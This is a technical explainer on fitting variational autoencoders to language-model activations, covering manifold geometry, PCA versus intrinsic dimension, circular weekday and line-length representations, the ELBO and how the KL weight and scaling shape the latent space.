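# Variational autoencoders for manifold learning in neural network activations, and whether the latent geometry is real

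## What would it mean for a network's activations to lie on a manifold?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together, one to compress data into a few numbers and the other to rebuild the data from them. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained VAEs on the internal states of language models. They used the compressed numbers to infer how many independent quantities a model represents, how those quantities vary, and how far apart two states lie. Such results depend on both the language model and the VAE's training objective, and the main difficulty of the method is separating the two influences.

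An internal state of a language model is a list of thousands of numbers. The hope behind the method is that the states that occur in practice fill only a thin, curved sheet, called a manifold, within the space of all possible lists.

### Activations and the space around them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A transformer, the standard design for such models, then updates the list through a stack of layers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes two kinds of component in these layers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list on its own. Each computes a result from the current list and adds it to that list. The running total is called the residual stream.

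An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. If we treat each number as a coordinate, the activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called activation space. A million tokens give a cloud of a million points at every layer, and the question is what shape that cloud has.

### A hoop in a room

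Picture a thin wire hoop hanging at a tilt in a room. A position in the room takes three numbers, so the ambient dimension is three. An ant on the wire needs only one number, its angle θ around the hoop, so the hoop's intrinsic dimension is one. A formula turns the ant's angle into a position in the room:

x(θ) = c + r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

Here c is the centre of the hoop, r is its radius, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors in the hoop's plane.

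A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space around each of its points. A short stretch of a hoop looks like a straight line, and a small patch of a ball's surface looks like a plane. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado et al., 2022) gives this definition with two cautions that also apply to language models. First, an experiment records a cloud of points, which at best samples a manifold. Second, researchers often use "manifold" loosely to mean any low-dimensional structure.

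The angle θ is a coordinate, and coordinates are partly a matter of choice. The ant could measure from a different starting point, or use a scale that runs faster on one side of the hoop, without changing the wire. But any single number used to label the whole hoop must jump somewhere, as θ does when it goes from 360 degrees back to zero while the ant walks smoothly on. This follows from the hoop's topology, meaning the properties of a shape that survive any stretching or bending without tearing or gluing. A hoop squashed into an oval is still a loop, but a straight piece of wire can't become one unless its ends are joined.

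Bending the wire does change its curvature. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so smaller hoops curve more sharply. This curvature comes entirely from how the hoop sits in the surrounding space, so an ant that only measured lengths along the wire could not detect it. A surface can also have curvature that an ant could detect from measurements on the surface itself. On a ball, for example, the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Rolling up a flat sheet of paper doesn't create this kind of curvature, so the angles of a triangle on it still add up to 180 degrees, however tight the roll.

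Distances along a manifold also depend on what the network has learned. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows mathematically that a network that learns to categorize inputs should stretch its activation space near category boundaries and shrink it elsewhere, and illustrates the effect on handwritten digits. Equal changes in the input can therefore produce quite unequal changes in the activations.

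In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) formally states the manifold hypothesis for language models, which is that the activations at each layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far below the number of axes. In six models with 768 to 2,048 axes, Mabrok's estimates of intrinsic dimension peak at around 19 to 22, or 1 to 3 percent of the axes. These estimates are better evidence that the activations are low-dimensional than that they lie on a smooth manifold, because a dimension estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, even one made of separate clumps. Mabrok also cites statistical tests in which the raw token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, did not behave like a manifold.

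### Why principal component analysis overcounts

Principal component analysis (PCA) is usually the first tool for finding low-dimensional structure. It finds the direction along which the data points spread most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The number of directions needed to account for, say, 95 percent of the total variance serves as an estimate of the data's dimension.

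For points spread evenly around the hoop, the variance is r²/2 along u, r²/2 along v and zero along the third direction. PCA therefore finds two dimensions, although the ant needs only one coordinate. Further bending widens the gap. For a closed wire along the path (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos mθ, sin mθ), PCA finds 2m dimensions with equal variance, but the ant still needs only θ. PCA measures the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which for a curved object is larger than its intrinsic dimension.

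Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both quantities in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses the ratio μ of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If the points lie on a k-dimensional manifold at locally even density, μ exceeds any value m ≥ 1 with probability m⁻ᵏ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a curve, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting k to the observed ratios gave an intrinsic dimension of the order of ten, whatever the width of the model. The number of principal components needed to explain 99 percent of the variance was of the order of a thousand and grew in proportion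 to the width.

Bending may not explain all of that gap. Nearest-neighbour estimators tend to give values that are too low when points are few and the true dimension is high, and a 99 percent threshold also counts faint variation spread over many directions. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) makes the general point that manifold dimension, covariance rank and the number of statistical factors are different properties and need not agree. Nonlinear methods are also not always worth their extra complexity. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues found that linear methods often gave similar results on several sets of brain recordings.

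### The days of the week and the length of a line

Two findings show what curved structure in a language model looks like. In the first, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. The paper grouped dictionary directions that point roughly the same way, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results using PCA. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one group responded to the names of days, and the seven days sat around a circle in calendar order. Months and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles. The first principal component usually measured how strongly the group responded, and the circles appeared in the second and third, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

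The team picked the views that showed the circles best, so they may have been reading patterns into noise. The calendar order of the points mostly answers this concern. Seven points placed at random around a circle, one for each day of the week, would fall into calendar order in either direction once in 360 tries. Twelve points, one for each month, would do so once in about 20 million. A search through 1,000 groups, with a handful of views of each, would be very unlikely to find the months in order by chance.

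It is less clear whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, and they took this as a sign of continuity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The hour moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8 percent) lay outside the circle's plane. In natural web text, the activations fell into seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that a given context causes in all seven days alike.

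On this evidence, the arcs between the days come from the curve that researchers draw through seven averages. Strictly speaking, seven separate points are a zero-dimensional manifold. Gupta and colleagues do not dismiss the circular arrangement itself, and they concede that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them.

The number of characters in a line of text is a better candidate for a curve. When a document breaks its lines at a fixed width, a model that predicts the next token must track the length of the current line, although its input contains only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They first used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and found ten features. Each is active over its own range of line lengths,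 and neighbouring ranges overlap. They then averaged the activations after an early layer for every count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The averages trace a twisting curve. The count alone determines the position along it, yet PCA needs six components to reach 95 percent of the variance.

A linear probe, which is a regression from activations to the count, would not have revealed the bend. It reached an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect prediction), but a curve can also give a high R² if it advances steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does. Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise. Along a straight line, 150 positions would either crowd together or need an enormous range of values, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. A rippling curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with only a few dimensions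 and a moderate range of values.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the curve in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, where character counts form a helix and three principal components hold 96.8 percent of the variance of the averages. However, Bassi and Tomar (2026) point out in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* that PCA on averages describes the centres of groups, and individual tokens may scatter widely around them. When Todd and colleagues fitted an ideal helix to individual tokens, it captured 69 percent of the variance.

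### What a VAE would add

Neither discovery involved a VAE. The researchers used dictionary features to find where to look, then relied on labels they already had, such as the name of the day or the number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this works well for known continuous variables but becomes hard for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise. For those, a method has to find the coordinates from the activations alone.

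PCA can do that, and it provides a map in both directions that Ning and colleagues reuse on new activations, but the map is flat. Two popular nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, can follow a curved sheet. They arrange the given points in a picture so that neighbours stay neighbours. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing a new activation in the picture or for turning a point in the picture back into an activation. UMAP software can place new activations and approximately map points back, but neither method models how probable an activation is.

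A VAE learns a curved map from activations to a small latent space and another map back, called the decoder. Both apply to points outside the training data, and the decoder corresponds to the formula x(θ) for the hoop. A VAE also defines a density, which assigns a probability to each region of activation space. In principle, a density could settle the weekday dispute, since it distinguishes a filled ring from seven clusters with gaps between them.

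### Four senses of "real"

The angle on a hoop deserves trust because the hoop was there before anyone measured it. Latent structure in a VAE might be real in that way or in weaker ways, and four senses need separate names:

- It belongs to the activation distribution and not to the method. Other adequate methods would find it, and the same method would not find it in data that lack it.
- It returns on retraining, when somebody fits the VAE again from a new random start or, more demandingly, trains the language model itself again.
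- It matches a known variable, such as the day of the week or the number of characters.
- The network's later computation uses it, so that changing it changes the network's behaviour in the way the structure predicts.

None of these guarantees the others. Fitting a closed curve through the seven weekday averages gives the same ring every time, but the arcs between the averages do not belong to the activation distribution. Conversely, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes independently trained networks that place the same inputs at incompatible coordinates, sometimes in spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The angles between inputs are still similar enough across networks that parts of two such networks can work together without further training.

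A structure can pass statistical tests without matching anything people recognise. Engels and colleagues scored their 1,000 groups on whether each formed a feature that no rotation could split into simpler parts. The three circular groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and the team could not tell whether the high-scoring groups they failed to interpret represent anything. Activations can also carry information about a known variable without forming a clean curve. Bassi and Tomar could partly predict a number's order of magnitude from activations in three models, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on unseen text, but the averages needed four or five components and showed no clear order.

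The easiest mistake is to assume that the network uses a manifold found in its activations. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions like "two days from Monday" correctly, while guessing among the seven days would get 7 right on average. Larger models do better, and their circle carries information that affects the answers. When Engels and colleagues overwrote the position on the circle in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the answers shifted almost as much as when they replaced the layer's entire activation for that token.

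*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out dates by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never produced a month. The addition uses other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model uses the circle of months to identify the month in the question, but the circle's twelve-step shape plays no part in the sum.

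## How does a variational autoencoder work, and what does each term of its objective do?

A VAE fitted to activations models each activation as the output of a function whose input is a few randomly drawn numbers. Training searches for a function that makes the observed activations probable. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed the method independently and published it within weeks of each other. Kingma and Welling fitted their VAEs to images of handwritten digits and faces, but the method works on any list of numbers, including an activation.

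The VAEs examined here take the activations of an already trained language model as their data. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes LangVAE and similar systems, which instead build the VAE out of pretrained language models and give each sentence a code.

### From random numbers to activations

The recipe has two steps. First, draw a code z, a list of k numbers, from the prior. The usual prior is the standard Gaussian N(0, I), under which the k numbers are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Second, feed z to the decoder, a neural network f whose output f(z) is a point in activation space, and add Gaussian noise of variance γ to each of the D coordinates:

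x = f(z) + noise, so p(x | z) = N(f(z), γI)

This prior has no parameters to learn, so the decoder alone must map the Gaussian to the shape of the data. For points spread evenly around the tilted hoop, one latent number is enough. The decoder can compute the fraction of the Gaussian that lies below z and place the output that fraction of a full turn around the hoop. A code of zero then lands halfway around, and very large positive and negative codes meet at the starting point.

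To judge a decoder, we need the probability density it assigns to an observed activation x. Many different codes could have produced x, so the density is an integral over all of them:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

The integral has no closed-form solution because it contains a neural network. Estimating it by random sampling works poorly because most codes decode to points far from x. If only a tenth of the range of each latent number gives a good match, then with ten latent numbers only one draw in ten billion matches on all of them. The posterior p(z | x), the distribution of codes that could have produced x, is also intractable because computing it requires the same integral.

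A second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior. It takes x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each latent number, which together define a Gaussian q(z | x). This Gaussian treats the latent numbers as independent given x. Kingma and Welling describe this independence as a simplifying choice, not a limit of the method, but most VAEs also assume it. The same encoder is used for every activation, so encoding a new one takes a single pass.

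### The evidence lower bound

The training objective follows from Bayes' rule, which for any code z gives

p(x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(z | x)

Take logarithms, then add and subtract log q(z | x):

log p(x) = log p(x | z) − log [q(z | x) / p(z)] + log [q(z | x) / p(z | x)]

The left side does not depend on z, so it stays the same when we average both sides over codes drawn from the encoder:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

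E_q stands for that average. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The last term contains the unknown posterior, but it can't be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on log p(x). This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

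The missing term measures how badly the encoder approximates the posterior. Training can therefore raise the ELBO by making the activations more probable or by improving the approximation. A decoder that gives the activations slightly lower probability can still have a higher ELBO if its posteriors have a shape that the encoder can produce, so the form of the encoder influences the decoder and, through it, the layout of the latent space.

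### Passing gradients through a random draw

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires computing how a small change in each weight would change the objective. The first term of the ELBO is an average over codes drawn at random from a distribution set by the encoder's weights, and one can't differentiate directly through the random draw. Kingma and Welling note that the usual workaround gives gradient estimates too noisy to be practical.

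Both founding papers solve this by moving the randomness elsewhere. Draw ε from a standard Gaussian that has nothing to do with the network, and set

zⱼ = μⱼ(x) + σⱼ(x) εⱼ

The code z has the same distribution as before, but for a given ε it is now a smooth function of the encoder's outputs. The derivative of zⱼ is 1 with respect to μⱼ and εⱼ with respect to σⱼ, so gradients can pass from the reconstruction back through the decoder and z into the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per data point was enough when they processed 100 data points at a time. Rezende and colleagues first derived a more general rule for Gaussians, but it requires second derivatives, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of latent dimensions. They use the substitution because it takes less computation.

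### How the two terms conflict

With a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian encoder, the KL term needs no sampling. Each latent dimension contributes

KLⱼ = ½ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

If the encoder maps an activation to mean 1 and variance 0.25 in one dimension, the KL divergence from the standard normal prior is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) ≈ 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) The nonzero mean contributes 0.5 nats, and the variance being smaller than 1 contributes 0.32. The divergence is zero only when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. If the encoder outputs these values for every input, the code carries no information about the input.

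The reconstruction term also has a simple form, apart from the average over codes:

−log p(x | z) = ‖x − f(z)‖² / (2γ) + (D/2) ln(2πγ)

On its own, the reconstruction term favours precise codes that are far apart, so that the decoder can distinguish every activation. The KL term makes codes less precise and pulls them towards the origin, so neighbouring codes overlap. When two activations have overlapping codes, the decoder sometimes receives the same z for both, and its best output is something in between. This adds little reconstruction error if the two activations are similar, so the combined objective tends to place similar activations near each other.

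A short calculation shows where the balance settles. Suppose that, near some code, the decoded point moves a distance s for each unit of change in one latent dimension. Randomness of variance σ² in that dimension adds about s²σ²/(2γ) to the reconstruction cost. Adding the KL cost and minimising over σ² gives

σ² = γ / (γ + s²)

The variance of 0.25 in the example is therefore the best value for a decoder with s² = 3γ. Halving γ without changing the decoder would lower the best variance to 1/7, even though the language model would be the same. If the decoder does not use a dimension, s is zero and σ² returns to 1. Such a dimension is called inactive. If a dimension that could have been useful becomes inactive, this is called posterior collapse.

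### β is an assumption about noise

In practice, most people do not write down γ. They minimise squared error plus a weighted KL term:

loss = ‖x − f(z)‖² + β KL

Dividing the loss by β gives ‖x − f(z)‖²/β + KL, which is minimized by the same parameters. A Gaussian decoder with variance γ gives ‖x − f(z)‖²/(2γ) + KL, plus a constant if γ is fixed. The two match when γ = β/2, so choosing β means assuming how far an activation typically lies from its reconstruction.

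*Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) makes this connection for VAEs trained on images and video. The exact factor depends on how the loss is written. If the loss uses half the squared error, as theirs does, the matching variance is β, although the paper gives β/2. Implementation can create a much larger discrepancy, because, as Rybkin and colleagues warn, common implementations average the squared error over coordinates when the ELBO calls for a sum. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates and β = 1, averaging the squared error while summing the KL term implies γ = 2,048, whereas summing both implies γ = 0.5.

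The scale of the activations also affects the balance between the squared error and the KL term. Multiplying every activation by c multiplies the squared error by c², once the decoder has adjusted, but leaves the KL term unchanged. Minimising c² × error + β × KL is the same as minimising error + (β/c²) × KL, so scaling the activations up tenfold has the same effect as dividing β by 100.

The KL weight β can determine whether a VAE captures a structure at all. If a VAE ignores its input, so that the encoder always returns the prior and the decoder always returns the mean activation, its KL divergence is zero and its average loss is V, the total variance of the data over all coordinates. The best VAE can't have a higher loss than this one, so its average KL divergence is at most V/β. That average is an upper limit on the information the code holds about the activation, so this information is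 also at most V/β.

Ning and colleagues offer the option of rescaling every activation to length 1 before PCA or UMAP, because this brings out direction and removes differences in length. The total variance V is then at most 1, so a VAE with β = 1 could keep no more than 1 nat. Telling seven equally common weekdays apart takes ln 7 ≈ 1.95 nats, so this VAE would blur the weekday circle however clear it was in the activations. Rescaling each of 4,096 coordinates to variance 1 instead would raise the limit to 4,096 nats with the same β.

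Such settings can be hard to reconstruct from a paper, as two studies of language models show. Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026), in *潜在多様体に基づく中間推論のステアリング*, train VAEs on activations from step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, then use the latent space to push the model towards better reasoning. Their loss is squared error plus an unweighted KL term, so β = 1 and γ = ½ for all six language models. The paper does not give the layer, the latent size or any rescaling.

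Their steering strengths suggest that γ may not be comparable across models. They searched strengths, meaning the distance they move an activation, up to 10 in the Llama 3.2 models but up to 300 in the Qwen3 models, most likely because Qwen3's activations are much larger. If so, without rescaling, noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 per coordinate would be far smaller relative to the data in Qwen3 than in Llama.

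*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses VAEs to measure distances between activations. It also minimises squared error plus β KL, but its appendix on the VAEs doesn't report β, the latent size or how the inputs were scaled, so a reader can't work out what γ was assumed.

### Choices that arise with activations

A VAE models the distribution of whichever activations researchers choose to give it. Kazama and colleagues use the activation at the last token of each partial solution. Raval and colleagues collect activations from a fixed layer for one concept at a time, such as power-seeking. For their steering experiments, they picked layers where activations for the two sides of a concept separate well, namely layer 10 of the smallest Llama 3.2 model and layer 22 of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

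Their data sets pair each question with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Activations from such data may well form two groups with little in between, and a good VAE would reproduce the gap. But the gap would come partly from how the questions and answers were written, so it would not show that the model's activations divide this way in ordinary text.

The layer also affects the scale, because the residual stream tends to grow from one layer to the next. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), steering Gemma-2-2B across layers 12 to 23 requires a steering vector that grows in proportion to the average length of the activations at each layer. If the spread of the activations doubles between two layers, training a VAE with the same β at both has the effect of using a quarter of that β at the later one. Comparing latent spaces across layers would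 then mix changes in the language model with changes in the VAE's settings, unless the researcher rescales the activations at each layer or learns γ.

Scaling a whole layer by one factor doesn't change the relative variances of its coordinates. In many language models, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. A coordinate with 100 times the standard deviation of the others has 10,000 times their variance. In a layer of 4,096 otherwise equal coordinates, it would account for 71 percent of the total variance, so squared error would reward the VAE mainly for reproducing that one coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the imbalance, but it also gives coordinates that carry almost no information the same weight as those that matter. With or without this scaling, the weights in the squared error don't depend on which coordinates the later layers read.

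Running PCA first makes the VAE smaller and faster. Rotating the data onto its principal components leaves all distances unchanged, so that step is harmless. Dropping the low-variance components removes directions that the VAE can never recover, and the network may be using some of them. Some people also rescale the remaining components to equal variance. This enlarges the lowest-variance ones most and changes the shape of any curve in the data, so a circle can become an ellipse or the reverse.

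The latent size k usually does not have to be chosen precisely. When Kingma and Welling gave their VAEs more latent dimensions than the images needed, the models did not overfit, because the KL term discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions. Researchers therefore often choose a large k and see how many dimensions stay active. To plot the latent space directly, however, k has to be two or three, and the VAE must compress the data into that many dimensions even if the data need more.

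Early in training, the KL term may push the encoder back to the prior before the decoder has learned to use the code. A common remedy is to start with a small β and raise it gradually, as Raval and colleagues do to keep training stable. Because γ = β/2, this also raises the assumed noise from a very low starting value. The final β defines the objective, but the schedule can still affect which of several solutions training reaches.

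The remaining choice is whether to fix γ or learn it. For a given decoder, the best single γ has a simple formula: it equals the average squared error per coordinate. Rybkin and colleagues compute it directly from each batch of data. With that value inserted, the loss becomes, up to a constant,

(D/2) ln(average squared error per coordinate) + KL

Multiplying all activations by c now only adds the constant D ln c, so the overall units no longer affect the result, though differences in scale between coordinates still do. However, a learned γ may shrink towards zero and make training unstable. Rybkin and colleagues found that a single shared γ was stable on images, while letting the decoder output a separate variance for every pixel worked less well and was prone to numerical problems. They did not test activations.

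Raval and colleagues describe decoders that output both a mean and a variance, but the loss in their appendix is squared error, with no likelihood term that would let a decoder learn the variance. This matters for their distances because the metric in their main text depends on how the variance changes across the latent space.

γ also means something different for activations than for images. A camera adds noise to a picture, but a language model given the same text normally computes the same activation each time, so the decoder's "noise" is everything about the activation that the code leaves out, such as information about the rest of the sentence. This noise is unlikely to be Gaussian or equally strong in every direction, although the VAE assumes both.

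γ also limits the detail in the density that the VAE learns. Two equal Gaussian clusters merge into a single hump when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. If neighbouring weekdays lie closer together than 2√γ, the VAE's density will have no gap between them, even if the activations never fall there. In that case, a filled-in ring would not be evidence against the seven separate clusters that Gupta and colleagues found.

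### Fitting a VAE without running the network

All of these VAEs learn from a sample of activations, so behaviour that is very rare in the sample has almost no effect on the latent space. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, explored a way around this. *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, by Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, shows that for a simple kind of network one can calculate the VAE's loss from the network's weights, without running the network on any inputs.

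Each step of their network is linear except in one direction:

x₂ = A x₁ + w ψ(⟨A x₁, u⟩)

Here A is a matrix, u and w are vectors, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, and ψ is a simple nonlinear function of one number. They assume that the activations x₁ entering the step are a sum of independent features plus Gaussian noise, x₁ = B₁z₁ + noise. The features need not be Gaussian. They want a VAE that describes the outputs x₂ in the same form, B₂z₂ + noise.

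The encoder's distribution for each latent feature can depend on x₂ only through t numbers, each a linear function of x₂. The average loss over all possible activations then depends only on the joint distributions of a few such numbers at a time. These can be calculated exactly up to rounding, because each number is a sum of independent contributions, passed through a single nonlinearity. The calculation places possible values on a grid and combines the contributions one by one. The amount of computation grows polynomially with the size of the network but exponentially with t, so the calculation is practical only when t is small. The fitted description of x₂ then becomes the input description for the next step, and the process repeats through the network.

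Christiano and colleagues call the result an existence proof and acknowledge its weaknesses. Real features are often not independent. Because each step allows only one nonlinear direction, imitating one layer of an ordinary network takes as many steps as the layer has units, and errors build up with each step. A chain of good approximations is not guaranteed to end close to the true distribution. The method was developed to handle rare events but gives them no special weight, and two distributions can be close on average while assigning very different probabilities to a very unlikely event. The decoder is also linear, so the method could not learn a curved map like the hoop's.

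One weakness is in the ELBO itself. Suppose the step does nothing, so that x₂ = x₁, and the exact description of x₁ is known. The best VAE should return that description, but Christiano and colleagues report a case in which it does not, with two on-or-off features that point in nearly the same direction. The probable reason is that an activation with one feature on looks much the same whichever feature it is. Given the activation, if the first feature is on, the second is probably off. The encoder treats the features as independent and can't represent this, so a slightly wrong decoder has a higher ELBO than the correct one. More data would not correct the error, since the calculation already uses the exact distribution.

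## What shape does the objective give the latent space, whatever the data?

The error Christiano and colleagues reported came from the objective, because their calculation used the exact distribution of the data. For a VAE with a linear decoder, one can work out everything the objective contributes to the latent space. A linear decoder can't fit a curve, but the main features of its solution also appear, less exactly, with a deep decoder.

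### The linear VAE, solved exactly

Let the decoder be f(z) = Wz + m, where m is the mean activation and W is a matrix with one column for each latent dimension. Since the codes are Gaussian, the activations the VAE generates are Gaussian too, with covariance WWᵀ + γI. This model is called probabilistic PCA, and Tipping and Bishop solved it in 1999. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that a linear VAE has the same optimum.

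The solution is easiest to see one direction at a time. Suppose the activations have variance λ along one principal component, and the decoder stretches one latent dimension along it by a gain w. The model then predicts a variance of v = w² + γ. Up to a constant, the average negative log-likelihood along that component is

½ (ln v + λ/v)

which is smallest when v = λ. But v can't be less than γ, because w² can't be negative. The best gain is therefore √(λ − γ) if λ exceeds γ, and zero otherwise. For all directions together,

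W = U(Λ − γI)^½ R

The columns of U are the principal components that the decoder keeps, Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, and R is any rotation of the latent space. If more than k components have a variance above γ, the decoder keeps the k with the largest variances.

Without a rotation (R = I), the encoder measures how far the activation lies from the mean along each component and multiplies this distance by √(λ − γ)/λ to get the mean of the code. The variance it outputs is γ/λ. Over the whole data set, the encoded means have variance 1 − γ/λ, and the average KL term is ½ ln(λ/γ).

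Take activations with variances of 100, 4 and 0.5 along three principal components, and set γ = 1:

| Variance in the data | Decoder gain | Variance of the encoded means | Encoder variance | Average KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first component has 25 times the variance of the second in activation space, but only 1.3 times in latent space. An ellipse five times as long as it is wide therefore becomes only 1.15 times as long as it is wide. Only the decoder gains retain the original proportions, so a plot of the codes doesn't show them.

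Adding the encoder variance to the variance of the means gives exactly 1 in both active dimensions. This roundness doesn't depend on the decoder being linear. If any VAE fits the data perfectly and its encoder matches the true posterior, the average of the encoder's distributions over the data is

∫ p(z | x) p(x) dx = p(z)

which is the prior. A hoop, a flat sheet and seven separate clusters would all give a round Gaussian cloud of codes. The cloud is a sign of a good fit and says nothing about the shape of the data.

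The third component disappears because its variance is below γ. With γ = 0.1, it would remain, and the encoded means would have variances of 0.999, 0.975 and 0.8. With γ = 5, only the first component would remain. With β = 1 and activations rescaled to length 1, at most one component can remain, because any component that does must have more than half of the total variance.

A component below the threshold may still affect the network's outputs, because the VAE's objective does not depend on how later layers use it. Suppose the third component were multiplied by 10 and the weight applied to it were divided by 10. The network's outputs would stay the same, but the component's variance would rise from 0.5 to 50, and it would rank second in the latent space.

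### Why the axes follow the principal components

The rotation R cancels out of WWᵀ, so every rotation gives the activations the same probability. Probabilistic PCA therefore finds a plane but no preferred axes within it. A VAE does pick out axes, because its encoder makes the simplifying assumption that the latent numbers are independent given the activation.

The true posterior has covariance γM⁻¹, where M = WᵀW + γI. With no rotation, M is diagonal and the encoder can match the posterior exactly. Under most rotations, the latent numbers are correlated given the activation. The encoder can't represent this, and even with the best encoder the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by

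½ (ln det(diag M) − ln det M)

where diag M is M with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. In the example, turning the two active axes by 45 degrees changes the diagonal entries of M from 100 and 4 to 52 and 52, while its determinant stays at 400. The ELBO drops by ½ ln(52²/400) ≈ 0.96 nats per activation, although the density is exactly the same. Lucas and colleagues proved that a small rotation can always improve a misaligned solution, so the optimum has the principal components as the columns of W, apart from their order and signs.

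The objective favours these axes only weakly when two variances are close. For variances of 5 and 4, rotating the axes by 45 degrees worsens the objective by only 0.006 nats. For equal variances, rotating them has no effect, so a linear VAE has no preferred axes in the plane of the hoop.

The alignment remains even with a more flexible encoder. *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2017) allows any class of encoders that includes the linear ones, and shows that the decoder's columns are still perpendicular at the optimum and that unneeded columns shrink to exactly zero. The objective does not determine which latent dimensions encode which components. With ten latent dimensions and two components, there are 90 equally good assignments, which matters when comparing retrained VAEs.

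Principal components need not be the features a network uses. Suppose a layer has two independent features of equal variance, represented along directions 60 degrees apart. The principal components are their sum and their difference. A linear VAE would align its axes with these mixtures rather than with the individual features.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) extended the argument to nonlinear decoders, which are nearly linear over a small enough region. The encoder's noise adds the sum of sⱼ²σⱼ² to the squared error, where sⱼ is again the distance the decoded point moves per unit of latent dimension j. For a fixed KL divergence, the minimum of this sum grows with the product of the sⱼ.

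Rotating the latent axes changes the individual sⱼ, but not the volume that a small latent cube covers once decoded. Among boxes of a given volume, slanted or not, the product of the edge lengths is smallest when the edges are perpendicular. The best axes are therefore those whose decoded directions are perpendicular. In the three-variance example, a 45-degree turn would nearly triple the error from noise at the same total precision.

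The proof considers the noise error separately from the rest of the loss and assumes that every latent dimension is either inactive or very precise. On the image and synthetic data sets that Rolínek and colleagues tried, the resulting approximation stayed within 3 percent of the true KL term for over 90 percent of training. It would be less accurate for a dimension with an encoder variance of 0.25, like the second one in the example. A VAE trained on language-model activations may have many such dimensions, since the variance of the activations tails off over hundreds of principal components.

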